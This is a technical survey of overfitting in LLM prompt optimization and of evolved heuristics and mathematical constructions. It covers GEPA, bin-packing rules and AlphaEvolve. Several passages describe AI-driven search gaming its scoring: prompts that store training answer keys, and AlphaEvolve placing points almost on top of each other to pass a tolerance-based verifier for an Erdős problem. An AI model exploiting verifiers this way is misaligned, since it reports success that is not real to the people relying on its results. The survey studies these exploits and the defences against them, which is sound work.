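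These samples are small. Judging from the main test, the change on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The true gain on the training questions could be from slightly below zero to about 0.22, which just includes the validation gain of 0.202. The difference between 0.071 and 0.154 is also within the noise for 48 questions per group, so it does not show that the answer key did harm.

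The stronger evidence is that both prompts passed the answer check on 22 of the 24 training questions (92%). The agent could already find nearly all the answers by searching, so the answer key could add almost nothing, and the scoring separates good reports from poor ones mostly by their citations. An answer key could help much more in a task where the model can't look things up. Lumer and colleagues expect stronger pressure to memorize in narrow domains where the same names and facts keep recurring.

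The key also could not have inflated the validation score, because it held answers to training questions and the validation questions came from other articles. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.123 to choosing the best of several candidates on 24 tasks with a judge whose verdicts vary. A winner's curse estimate roughly supports this explanation. With seven candidates and the spread above, luck would add about 0.06 to the winning score on average, and a single run can differ from that average by another 0.06. Across the three runs, the gap between validation and held-out gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, which also looks more like noise than a fixed amount of memorized reward.

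### The rules that carried over

The rest of the prompt consisted of instructions that apply to any topic: put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. On a sample of 200 test tasks, scores for working links, relevance and factual support each rose by about 0.09.

Even a rule that works on every topic can depend on the evaluator. For example, citing only pages in the collection helps because the evaluator counts a link as working only if it points to one of them. The rule would need to change for an agent that searches the open web.

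GEPA could find such rules because the evaluator's feedback showed which part of the score had gone wrong. In a separate experiment, Lumer and colleagues varied this feedback and ran two searches with each version. They scored all the resulting prompts on the same 120 held-out tasks with the same evaluator.

| Evaluator used during the search | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate feedback on each part of the score | 0.118 | 0.075 |
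| The same, with scores on a coarse three-level scale | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| The same as the first, with each report scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

The gain failed to transfer only in the last version, which gave GEPA a single number as feedback. Each version was tested with only two searches, so the ranking of the first three means little. The loss in the last version comes from one search, which raised the validation score but lowered the held-out score. The other search accepted no new prompt. This suggests that GEPA found nothing useful without detailed feedback, but it is too little evidence to conclude that a single number makes prompts worse.

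The researchers also tested how much of the gain came from the general rules alone. They deleted the answer keys and two examples containing answers from the winning prompts, then scored the resulting "hand-written recipe" on 100 held-out tasks. The original prompts scored 0.684, the recipe 0.731 and the full winning prompts 0.767, so the recipe recovered about 57% of the gain. Neither the recipe's gain over the original prompts nor the full prompts' gain over the recipe is statistically secure. The interval for the recipe's gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106. Despite its name, the recipe came from an optimized prompt, so the test shows how much the rules help once someone has them, but not that an engineer would have written the same rules without the search.

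These results all come from one agent working on one collection of news articles, with language models as judges. One of the researchers checked the judges by labelling 48 citations without seeing their verdicts. The factual-support judge agreed with the researcher on 80% of the citations. The relevance judge agreed on 78%, but its agreement beyond chance was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. There was also a gain when Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, was the judge, but that test covered only 12 tasks.

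### Cases where tuning hurt or hid a difference

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports that GEPA lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on difficult arithmetic word problems. The plain starting prompt scored 62.4% on the 50 test questions, while the prompts GEPA produced from 30 training questions averaged 34.0% over five runs. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting. With a training set this small, a few similar failures can dominate what the rewriting model reads and push the prompt toward a narrow strategy.

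Other numbers in the same work don't fit this explanation well. An overfitted prompt should do well on its training questions, but in the one run with published training scores, GEPA raised accuracy on them only from 33.3% to 40.0%. The starting prompt scored 62.4% on the test questions, compared with 33.3% on the training questions. If the two sets were equally hard and scored the same way, a gap that large would occur in only about one in a hundred draws. The sets or the scoring therefore probably differed, and GEPA's low test score may have a cause other than memorized examples, such as answers in a format that the scorer rejects. Singh also notes that some training figures need checking, because 41.7% is not a possible score on 30 questions.

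The setup also differs from standard GEPA. Singh wrote a separate implementation and split the questions only into training and test sets, so there was no validation set on which the starting prompt could have outscored the optimized ones. GEPA did not lower scores in Singh's two other settings. The starting prompt and GEPA's prompts both scored 79.2% on logic puzzles, and with Llama 3.1 8B, GEPA reached 71.1%, up from about 70%.

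The MAGE result is therefore weak evidence that tuning on 30 examples ruins prompts. It better supports comparing any tuned prompt with a good untuned one, because a structured math prompt that Singh wrote by hand scored 70.0%, higher than any prompt the optimizers developed from the plain instruction.

A second case concerns the choice between tuned prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The agents play a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and a fixed rule combines their votes. Ji used a search modelled on GEPA to rewrite the three roles one at a time, in different orders. The search always built on the current best version instead of drawing on a pool.

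On the 24 development examples, the search that started with the skeptic and the one that started with the domain expert both got 16 right, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out examples, the first scored 59.17%, the second 50.83%, and the original prompts 53.33%. Overfitting had inflated the first prompt's development score by about 7.5 points and the second's by about 16. OPRO's argument fails in this case because the development score no longer identifies the better prompt.

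A tie on 24 items is unsurprising, because each item is worth 4.2 points and the standard error of such a score is about 10 points. The held-out difference probably overstates the true gap, because these two prompts were the best and worst of the eight versions that Ji scored on the 120 items. Repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points, and the better prompt's lead over the original is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested. A second set of 120 examples gave a similar gain of 5.0 points, which makes some real improvement more likely.

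The better prompt's new instructions said to accept valid paraphrases and to answer "not grounded" instead of abstaining when support is missing. The prompt corrected seven held-out examples and introduced no new errors. The original panel had abstained on all seven, and Ji's scoring counted abstentions as errors. The new rule is general rather than memorized, in that it works on new claims, but it mostly fits the panel to that scoring. A user who values an honest "can't tell" might not want the change. 49 of the 120 examples stayed wrong under every prompt tested.

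### Longer prompts and bans on hard-coded values

GEPA expanded the research agent's two prompts from a combined 1,069 words to 3,611. Two later rewrites exceeded 4,000 words and scored lower on validation (0.805 and 0.840, against 0.874 for the winner). Lumer and colleagues see this as evidence that prompt bloat, the buildup of instructions and facts that add length but no value, hurts performance. However, the drops are no larger than the noise on 24 tasks, so this evidence is weak.

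The tuned agent also used 32% more tokens per question, almost all of them input. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to the agent retrieving more material, though a longer prompt also adds input to every call. An answer stored in a prompt can also go out of date without lowering the score on the old questions. One attraction of tuning prompts instead of weights is that people can read the result, but this is harder when half of it is a list of old questions.

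One remedy is to forbid the optimizer from writing such lists. SkillOpt instructs its editing model to make only generalizable changes and not to hard-code values from particular tasks. It also filters out proposals tied to single examples and limits the size of each edit. Lumer and colleagues suggest, but did not try, combining such a rule with their own test and lowering the scores of prompts that share many words with the training questions.

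A ban of this kind would probably have removed the answer keys with little loss in performance, since deleting them (along with the two examples) lowered the held-out score by an amount the researchers could not distinguish from zero. But it can't catch a harmful instruction phrased as a general rule. For example, SkillOpt's harmful edit on HotpotQA was an instruction to include qualifiers in answers, and it contained no hard-coded value.

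Some bad lessons come from failures that no prompt could have prevented. If an agent can't buy an item because a website's purchase button is broken, the rewriting model may tell it to look for other ways to pay. *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such failures using tasks on a copy of the software platform GitLab. It sorted the tasks by whether the agent always solved them, never solved them, solved them erratically, or could learn to solve them with a better prompt. When GEPA trained on learnable and easy tasks together, it reached near-perfect accuracy on the learnable ones. With impossible or erratic tasks in place of the easy ones, it peaked at 12 of 16. These are scores on the training tasks, so they show that the poor signal hurt learning, but they don't measure transfer to new tasks.

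Their remedy is a second model that reviews each task's history, skips tasks that seem to give a misleading signal, and supplies earlier successful attempts for comparison. Across four websites, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the prompts, the average success rate on held-out tasks was 72.4% with the starting prompt, 78.7% with GEPA, and 82.1% with GEPA plus the reviewer.

### When a few examples are enough

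A small training set does not always lead to overfitting. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a useful prompt from two questions. Unlike the search loops described so far, their method uses reinforcement learning to update the weights of the model that writes the prompts. The model that answers the questions stays fixed, and the only feedback is whether each answer is right.

Gao and colleagues start from the observation that scores differ between prompts for two reasons. Some prompts are better, and the same prompt gives different answers each time the model runs. Suppose there are N prompts, prompt n has a true success rate p_n on one question, and the model answers M times with each. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

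(N − 1)/N² × Σ p_n(1 − p_n)/M + (1/N) × Σ (p_n − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average success rate. The first part is noise, and it shrinks as M grows. The second part is the real difference between prompts, which the optimizer needs to detect. Take two prompts with success rates of 60% and 40%. The second part is 0.01. With one answer per prompt the first part is 0.12, twelve times as large, and with 16 answers it falls to 0.0075.

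Using more questions also reduces the noise, but it can shrink the real difference between prompts. If one prompt suits algebra and another suits geometry, their average scores on a mixed exam may be almost equal. Gao and colleagues found this on AIME, a competition math exam. Training on all 30 questions from 2024 barely changed accuracy on the 2025 exam, which was 47.24% compared with 47.03% for the untuned model. Training on only the pair of questions on which the prompts' true success rates differed most raised it to 54.01%, and also improved accuracy on the 2026 exam and two rounds of another contest.

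The resulting prompt told the model to think aloud at length, including dead ends and doubts, which is advice that applies to any math problem. GEPA's prompt for the same exam included a passage about line segments of fixed length between the two axes, which would help with few other questions. GEPA's prompt scored 46.87%, so the example-specific material had no measurable effect, much like the research agent's answer key.

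Finding the two questions required an analysis of how prompts differ, which used 128 answers from each of 16 prompts on all 30 questions, more than 61,000 in total. Training on a second pair gave a smaller gain, to 50.10%. Training on a single question gave no real improvement in one case (47.81%) and a loss in another (44.95%). With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair raised accuracy only from 35.63% to 36.98%.

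The pattern reversed on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions about format and wording. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The training gain is the increase in the share of training questions answered correctly. The 294 test questions had types of constraint that did not appear in training.

| Training questions | Training gain (points) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
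| None (untuned) | – | 35.03 |
| 1 | 38 | 35.37 |
| 4 | 25 | 35.71 |
| 16 | 18 | 37.41 |
| 64 | 15 | 39.46 |

As the training set shrank, the training gain grew and the test gain almost disappeared. In this task, a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with the others, so extra questions add information without cancelling out the differences between prompts. Gao and colleagues conclude that the full set is better for uniform tasks and a small selected set is better for mixed ones. GEPA, with 32 training and 32 validation questions, reached 39.12% on the same test.

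Results from other domains mostly fit this. Yu and colleagues tuned prompts for an agent that handles retail customer requests, using 48 training and 32 validation tasks. GEPA raised success on 35 held-out tasks from 52.0% to 75.4%. All the tasks come from the same retail setting, so a lesson from one request is likely to apply to the next. That also makes the test easier to pass, and the result is little evidence of how the prompt would do in another business.

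A prompt tuned on much more data can also keep its gains on text from a different source. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) used GEPA to improve how language models spot errors in clinical text, with 2,189 training and 574 validation notes drawn from medical exam questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.6% on test notes of the same kind, and from 57.6% to 72.9% on hospital notes from the University of Washington, a source the optimizer never used. The gain was larger on the hospital notes, although the lower starting score also left more room for improvement. The two smallest models tested, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, gained almost nothing or lost accuracy on both kinds of notes.

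## Do evolved heuristics work on problem instances unlike those they were scored on?

A *heuristic* is a rule that finds a good solution quickly but does not guarantee the best one. Heuristics suit program search because they can be written as short programs and scored in seconds on sample problems, or *instances*. Evolved heuristics often do well on new instances from the distribution used in the search and badly on instances from other distributions. A lucky score during the search does not explain this failure, since a heuristic can do well on thousands of new instances from one distribution and still fail when the distribution changes.

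### Online bin packing

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before later items are known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. FunSearch used the problem as a showcase, and later systems reused its setup. The problem is convenient because the placement rule can be a short function that scores each bin, and the item goes into the highest-scoring one. Solutions are also easy to evaluate. The total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin is a lower bound on the number of bins, so researchers report the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds that bound.

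One of FunSearch's rules, which later researchers labelled FS1, shows how a scoring set can shape the code. The search scored it on instances with item sizes from 20 to 100. The rule scores each bin by the gap that would remain after adding the item. A gap of 3 units scores 3, a gap of 8 scores 0.9, and a gap of 60 scores 0.99. Given a choice between gaps of 8 and 60, FS1 chooses 60, while Best Fit, a hand-made rule from the 1970s, always chooses the smallest gap. FS1's choice makes sense for these instances because no item is small enough to fill a gap of 8. In a stream with many small items, the rule would avoid gaps that later items could fill.

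A second FunSearch rule, FSW, depends on the unit of measurement. For an item of size i and a bin with remaining space b, it starts from

(b − m)²/i + b²/i² + b²/i³

where m is the largest remaining space in any bin. Suppose someone measures the same items and bins in millimetres instead of centimetres. Every size becomes ten times larger, but the packing problem is the same. The first term grows tenfold, the second stays the same, and the third shrinks to a tenth, so the rule can choose a different bin. (The code then adjusts signs and subtracts neighbouring scores, which does not remove the dependence on units.) Best Fit makes the same choices in any unit. A search that scores rules at a single capacity has no way to penalize this fault.

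### Ten rules on 6,064 instances

The first tests of evolved packing rules were narrow. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a program search that evolves a plain-language description of each rule along with its code, used 30 instances, all from one Weibull distribution. Many researchers consider this skewed distribution closer to real scheduling data than a uniform one.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran a much broader test with 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, whose bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million. They compared five evolved rules with five hand-made ones. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch: FS1 and FS2, scored on the uniform instances described above, and FSW, scored on Weibull instances. The other two, EoH and EoC, came from the EoH project and were also products of Weibull scoring. (EoC is the version that evolved code without descriptions.) The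 hand-made rules were:

- *Next Fit* keeps a single bin open and starts a new one when an item does not fit.
- *First Fit* uses the earliest bin with room.
- *Best Fit* uses the fullest bin with room.
- *Worst Fit* uses the emptiest bin.
- *Almost Worst Fit* tries the second emptiest bin first.

The evolved rules did better than Best Fit on their own distributions. On Weibull instances with 10,000 items, FSW used 0.37% more bins than the lower bound and EoH 0.56% more, compared with 4.00% for Best Fit. But on the broad benchmark, Best Fit ranked first, with an average excess of 5.85%. FS1 ranked second and EoC fourth. FSW came last on every dataset, and its average excess was 113.21%, so it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. The ranking weights each dataset equally, so a dataset of 10 instances counts as much as one of 3,840.

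In its median dataset, Best Fit also matched or beat all the other rules on 92% of instances, compared with medians of 50% for EoC and 18% for First Fit. However, FS2 was the best rule on one dataset of 720 instances, though it did poorly overall, and EoC was the best on the only Weibull dataset. FSW was the worst on the Weibull dataset even though its search had used Weibull instances. The dataset had different Weibull parameters and a million items per instance.

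FS1 may do well because it is simple. When bins have a capacity of 500,000, almost every gap is far above the rule's thresholds, so nearly all bins get the same score of 0.99. If ties go to the earliest bin, FS1 acts like First Fit, which is a decent general rule.

### Retuning the constants

The evolved rules contain numbers that the search chose, such as FS1's thresholds. To test their effect, Sim and colleagues retuned them with a standard tuning program, using up to 5,000 evaluations on five instances from each rule's original distribution. The table gives the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds the lower bound on instances like those used in the search. OR1 and OR4 have the same item sizes but different numbers of items.

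| Test instances | Best Fit | Evolved rule | After retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 5.81 | FS1: 5.30 | 5.71 |
| OR4 | 4.94 | FS1: 2.47 | 5.16 |
| OR4 | 4.94 | FS2: 3.84 | 3.97 |
| Weibull, 1,000 items | 4.63 | FSW: 3.66 | 3.52 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.00 | FSW: 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.00 | EoH: 0.56 | 0.56 |

Across the whole benchmark, retuning improved FS2 and FSW by less than 1% and worsened EoH by 1% and FS1 by 2.5%. For EoC, a search through every setting found nothing better than the original constants. Sim and colleagues conclude that the rules are robust to changes in their constants and so specialized that tuning could not make them general.

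The results for FS1 do not fit the first conclusion. With its new constants, FS1 lost its lead over Best Fit on OR4, which means much of its advantage came from the specific values of its original constants. The second conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested, because each rule was tuned on its home distribution. Tuning on a mixture of all 12 datasets would test whether better constants could make these rules general.

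### A map of where each rule wins

The study also looked for the kinds of instances that favour each rule. An evolutionary algorithm reordered items until a chosen rule used fewer bins than any other. The researchers collected 100 such instances for every rule except Next Fit, for which they found none, leaving 900 instances for nine rules. They then treated each instance as a time series, reduced 209 measured features to 10, and projected the result onto a two-dimensional map (a method called *instance space analysis*).

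The instances that favoured evolved rules were mostly separate from those that favoured hand-made rules, with some overlap in the middle. Each rule from a Weibull search had its own region, separate from Best Fit's, while FS1 and FS2 shared a region with Best Fit.

Sim and colleagues then ran each rule on the 800 instances that favoured other rules and counted how often it came within 1% of the winner. The table compares these results with the same measure on the 12 datasets.

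| Rule | Within 1% on the evolved instances | Within 1% on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best Fit | 12% | 40% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
| EoH | 1% | 1.3% |
| FSW | 0% | 0.07% |

FS2 leads in the first column and Best Fit in the second. All the evolved instances had item sizes between 20 and 100, the range used in FS2's search, so the first test favoured FS2. Even a comparison of nine rules on 900 instances can therefore give a misleading ranking if all the instances share one distribution of sizes.

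This study is dated because it tested rules from searches published in 2023 and 2024. It also judged only finished rules, not what a search could find with a broader scoring set. Later work found the same weakness with a newer model. In *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran EoH with DeepSeek-V3 and tested the resulting rule on 94,500 varied bin-packing instances. It used 10.93% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 10.94% for Best Fit. The evolved rule's logic resembled Best Fit's, so it avoided FSW's collapse but barely improved on Best Fit.

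### A warehouse problem where the larger instances were kinder

New instances can also differ in difficulty, which complicates comparisons. Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Develop Heuristics for Emerging Optimization Problems*, evolved rules for rearranging pallets in a warehouse so that none blocks a more urgent one. The search scored each rule on ten layouts, each a single storage block, or *bay*, with 25 slots, 60% of them full. The best rule needed 12.5% more moves than the theoretical minimum on those ten layouts but 30.8% more on ten new ones of the same kind.

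The researchers attribute this to overfitting. The figure for an exact algorithm, which finds the optimum, also rose from 8.1% to 12.1%, so the new layouts were harder. The added difficulty accounts for about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

The runner-up, a rule from the original EoH method, scored 14.3% on the ten scoring layouts and 33.9% on the fresh ones. But it stayed below 5% in every configuration on warehouses with four or nine bays, also 60% full, while the top-scoring rule ranged from 16.5% to 48.5%. A user who chose by search score would have picked the worse rule for large warehouses.

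### The Olympiad tiling problem

An evaluator can leave out part of the problem even if it makes no errors and luck plays no role. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. For an n × n grid, an easy construction uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the optimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 36, that is 45 tiles instead of 70.

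Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that takes any n and returns a tiling. A program's score was based on the number of tiles plus a penalty for invalid tilings, averaged over many small and large grids after rescaling. The penalty was infinite for overlapping tiles but finite for rows or columns with the wrong number of uncovered squares, so near misses received partial credit. The prompt specified a construction that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36 and 2025.

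AlphaEvolve found the optimum for all perfect squares. Some programs produced the right tiling directly, while others arrived at one without identifying the principle behind it. On other grid sizes, a program from this experiment was only sometimes optimal. The best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that is best for all n, and the scores did not reward finding the general one. The request in the prompt did not make up for the grid sizes missing from the evaluator. Scoring on all values of n would be a simple change, and Georgiev and colleagues call it a natural next experiment.

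A program scored on a wide range of problem sizes can still fail to generalize. On the problem of small Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction and improved on it slightly, but the improvement used tricks that happened to work for small primes.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs sometimes generalized better when the model was shown less data. On several problems, including the tiling, they showed the model earlier solutions only for small n while scoring its programs on a wider range. They suggest that this encouraged more fundamental ideas. With few examples to imitate, the model probably has to find the pattern behind them to write a program that scores well on large cases. This finding does not mean that fewer scoring cases are better. In the same experiments, scoring a program on a family of related problems at once, such as many numbers of points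 and dimensions in geometry, significantly improved results.

### Scoring on several tasks at once

The obvious remedy is to score each rule on a wider range of instances, but a plain average can settle on a compromise that is mediocre everywhere. Meta-Optimization of Heuristics (MoH), introduced by Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization*, instead evolves the search procedure. A language model writes several candidate procedures, and each one evolves a separate rule for every training task. The procedure's score is

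Σ w_i × U_i, with w_i = s_i / Σ s_j

where U_i is the quality of the rule it found for task i and s_i is the size of that task's problems. The best procedure then writes the next ones. If the tasks are route-planning problems with 20, 50, 100 and 200 cities, the largest carries 200/370, or 54%, of the weight.

MoH trained on bin packing with 1,000 and 5,000 items at one capacity. On 15 combinations of capacity and number of items, its rules averaged 0.45% above the lower bound, compared with 0.68% for EoH and 1.61% for Best Fit. Each figure is the best of three runs. These tests all used Weibull instances, so they measure generalization to other sizes and capacities, not to other distributions. MoH also runs a further search, guided by scores, for each new task. Its results therefore show that the search procedure transfers, which is a weaker claim than saying that a finished rule transfers.

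A newer system, MECo, freezes its rules before the test. *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to delivery routing. The search scored rules on four versions of the problem, each with one extra constraint, such as delivery time windows or a limit on route length. The test used 12 other versions, consisting of the basic problem and 11 combinations of the constraints.

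MECo keeps a population of rules for each task and combines populations that transfer well to each other. If s(A→B) is the average cost of population A's rules on task B, the loss in that direction is

g(A→B) = max{0, [s(A→B) − s(B→B)] / |s(B→B)|}

and the *transfer gap* is the average of the losses in both directions. If rules for time windows cost 10% more than the native rules on the route-length task, and the reverse loss is 4%, the gap is 7%. MECo favours pairs with small gaps and, after the search, picks four rules that together cover many combinations of constraints.

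On the 12 unseen versions, MECo's average route length was 22.11, compared with 22.55 for MoH, 23.49 for EoH, and 23.69 for a simple rule that visits the nearest allowed customer. MECo's routes were 7% shorter than the simple rule's and 2% shorter than MoH's, but the reported spreads for MECo and MoH (±0.43 and ±0.57) overlap. For each version, every evolved method's figure comes from whichever of its four rules did best on the test instances. This is slightly easier than choosing one rule in advance, but a delivery company could plan each route with all four rules and keep the shortest.

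### Choosing the instances during the search

*DHEvo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the scoring set as the search proceeds. It addresses mixed-integer programming, which covers planning problems with linear constraints where some quantities must be whole numbers. Solvers often ignore the whole-number requirement at first, then round one variable after another until they reach a valid solution. DHEvo evolves the rule that decides which variable to round next.

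The system evolves rules for individual instances and ranks the rule-instance pairs by score. The best pairs seed the next round, and the search gradually narrows to a few instances without creating new ones. The reasoning is that high-scoring instances have a regular structure typical of their class, whereas averaging over all instances lets odd cases dominate.

Turning this selection off in DHEvo increased the average gap to the best solution by 8 to 22% on four classes of problems. Adding it to EoH cut EoH's gap by 21 to 57%. In the main comparison, DHEvo's gap on set-covering problems was 9.74, worse than a hand-made rule (8.13) and a learned method (3.58), and EoH beat DHEvo on another class. The tests used new instances of the same classes, so they provide little evidence about performance under a change of distribution.

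A high score can mean that an instance is typical or just that it is easy, so a search that selects instances by high scores may drop the hard ones and never find rules that handle them. DHEvo's results suggest that this did not happen on these benchmarks, but a user whose hardest cases matter most would need to check them separately.

### One rule for each kind of instance

InstSpecHH, the system in the study with 94,500 bin-packing instances, evolves a separate rule for each subclass of instances, rather than for each instance as its name suggests. Five features define a subclass: the number of items, their size distribution, their arrival order, the bin capacity, and the ratio of average item size to capacity. The system evolved rules for 3,150 of the 4,500 resulting subclasses, using 30 instances for each. It then tried the rules of the 20 most similar subclasses and kept the best one.

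On new instances from those 3,150 subclasses, the evolved rules had an average excess of 4.67%, compared with 10.94% for Best Fit. Without borrowing rules from similar subclasses, the average was 7.01%, so a search on one narrow subclass often missed a good rule that a search on a similar subclass had found. For the 1,350 subclasses left out of the search, a language model read a new instance's features and picked a rule from the nearest subclasses, which gave an average excess of 4.78%. Always using the closest subclass's rule gave 4.88%.

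The unseen subclasses are new combinations of feature values already in the grid, so the test does not cover sizes or distributions outside it. InstSpecHH also requires the features of a stream in advance, including whether items arrive in order of size, while Best Fit uses only the current item and the open bins. Part of the gain may come from that extra information.

Specialization can go further, with a separate search for each instance. In a comparison on 25 subclasses, EoH evolved a rule using only the instance it had to solve. The search took almost three hours per instance, and the resulting rules used 1,126 bins on average, compared with 1,102 for InstSpecHH's ready-made rules. EoH's rules did not need to generalize, so the limit was finding a good rule.

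### When a specialist is the right choice

A narrow rule is a good result if the problems it will be used on match the scoring set. A warehouse that packs one kind of goods gains nothing from a rule that also handles other kinds. On FSW's own 10,000-item instances, Best Fit wasted about ten times as many bins as FSW did. Sim and colleagues accept that evolved rules clearly beat hand-made ones on the class used in the search. The No Free Lunch theorem, which the MoH and InstSpecHH papers both cite, implies that no rule is best on every possible instance, so a rule that gains on one kind must lose on another.

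The evidence therefore mostly counts against claims that evolved heuristics are better in general. A FunSearch run also costs an estimated $800 to $1,400, while Best Fit costs nothing to design. A company that packs millions of similar bins could recover that cost quickly, but one whose orders change every month might not.

In practice, it is hard to know whether the scoring instances match the real ones closely enough. FSW came last on a Weibull dataset even though its scoring set was also Weibull, so a user who knew only the distribution family would have expected it to do well. Running both FSW and Best Fit on recent real orders would have exposed the problem before deployment.

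## How do evolved programs exploit the checks on mathematical constructions?

When program search looks for a single mathematical object, such as the 50-point network, the weak point is the verifier. It usually checks an approximation of the problem's rules, so it can accept an object that breaks them.

Most programs store numbers to about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. As a result, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and a test for exact equality with 0.3 fails. Programmers therefore count two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a small *tolerance*. Many problems also require a condition to hold at infinitely many points, such as a function staying positive on a whole interval, but a program can test only finitely many points.

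A search loop tends to find gaps in a verifier that an object designed without regard to the verifier would rarely hit by accident. Georgiev and colleagues trace the cheating they saw in AlphaEvolve to flaws such as verifiers that test positivity only at sample points, and cheap language models that gave unreliable answers during scoring. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of the team's 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Small improvements need the most careful checking, because a loose verifier can make a construction look slightly better than it is.

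### Points in almost the same place

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equidistant from it. Tao (2025), one of Georgiev's co-authors, describes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* how the team gave AlphaEvolve the task of finding one. The first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in virtually the same location.

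The triangle inequality explains why this works. For any vertex v and any two points a and b,

| |v − a| − |v − b| | ≤ |a − b|

so the distances from v to two points can't differ by more than the gap between the points. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁹ and four points form a cluster 10⁻¹⁰ wide. Seen from any other vertex, their distances differ by at most a tenth of the tolerance, and the verifier counts them as equal. Two such clusters at opposite ends of a circle form a convex polygon with eight vertices. Each vertex has the four points of the opposite cluster as its "equidistant" neighbours, so the verifier reports that Erdős's question is settled.

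Setting the tolerance to zero would not close this loophole. If the circle has diameter 1, the distances from one cluster to the other differ by less than 10⁻²⁰, so a computer that keeps 16 digits rounds them all to the same number.

Georgiev and colleagues changed the score instead. They scaled each polygon to diameter 1, found the four most nearly equal distances at each vertex, and measured how far these were from their average. They then divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. In the example above, the shortest side is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so the division multiplies the error by about 10²¹. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distances from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four. The penalty would also give a bad score to a genuine counterexample with one very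 short side.

The team added similar guards to other problems. In the puzzle about touching cylinders, the formula for the distance between two axes divides by a number that approaches zero as the axes become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. The verifier therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100. In a search for point sets without large convex polygons, any set with two points too close together, or three points too close to collinear, scored minus infinity.

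### Exact arithmetic and its limits

Tao recommends replacing rounded numbers with exact arithmetic where possible. If every coordinate is a fraction, every squared distance is too, and a program can compare fractions without rounding. The eight-point polygon then fails because its squared distances differ, even if only in the twentieth decimal place.

Exact arithmetic is slower because fractions gain digits with every operation, and it restricts the search to objects that fractions can describe. For example, no equilateral triangle in the plane has fractions for all its coordinates, so an exact search over such points can't find any shape that contains one. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this limit when they asked AlphaEvolve to place points and lines so that as many points as possible lie on the lines. Rounded numbers can't settle whether a point lies exactly on a line, so the team allowed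 only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. AlphaEvolve quickly found one of the main known constructions, a grid, but some arrangements of points and lines don't fit on any whole-number grid.

If the solution has irrational coordinates, a search can return only an approximation, and someone still has to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. One example is a *spherical design*, a set of points on a sphere such that, for every polynomial up to a given degree, the average over the points equals the average over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues used an error formula that is zero only for a true design and accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸. By this standard, AlphaEvolve found designs with 198, 200, 202 and 204 points for degree 19, and with 234 and 236 points for degree 21, all of which improve on published bounds. Nothing suggests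 that these are exploits, but the team calls them high-precision candidates and leaves the proof to future work.

The cylinders show how much computation the last step can take. AlphaEvolve placed seven cylinders in two hours with a total squared error of about 10⁻²³, so each distance between axes was within about 3 × 10⁻¹² of its target. Mathematicians had already proved that seven mutually touching cylinders exist, using computations that took about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the error below 0.003, which suggests that no solution exists but does not prove it.

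### What a tolerance is worth in circle packing

Tolerances are easier to remove when the conditions are inequalities. The most popular test problem for program search asks for 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, with the largest possible sum of radii. Two circles don't overlap if the distance d between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. A verifier with slack ε accepts them if

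r₁ + r₂ ≤ d + ε

and also lets each circle stick out of the square by up to ε.

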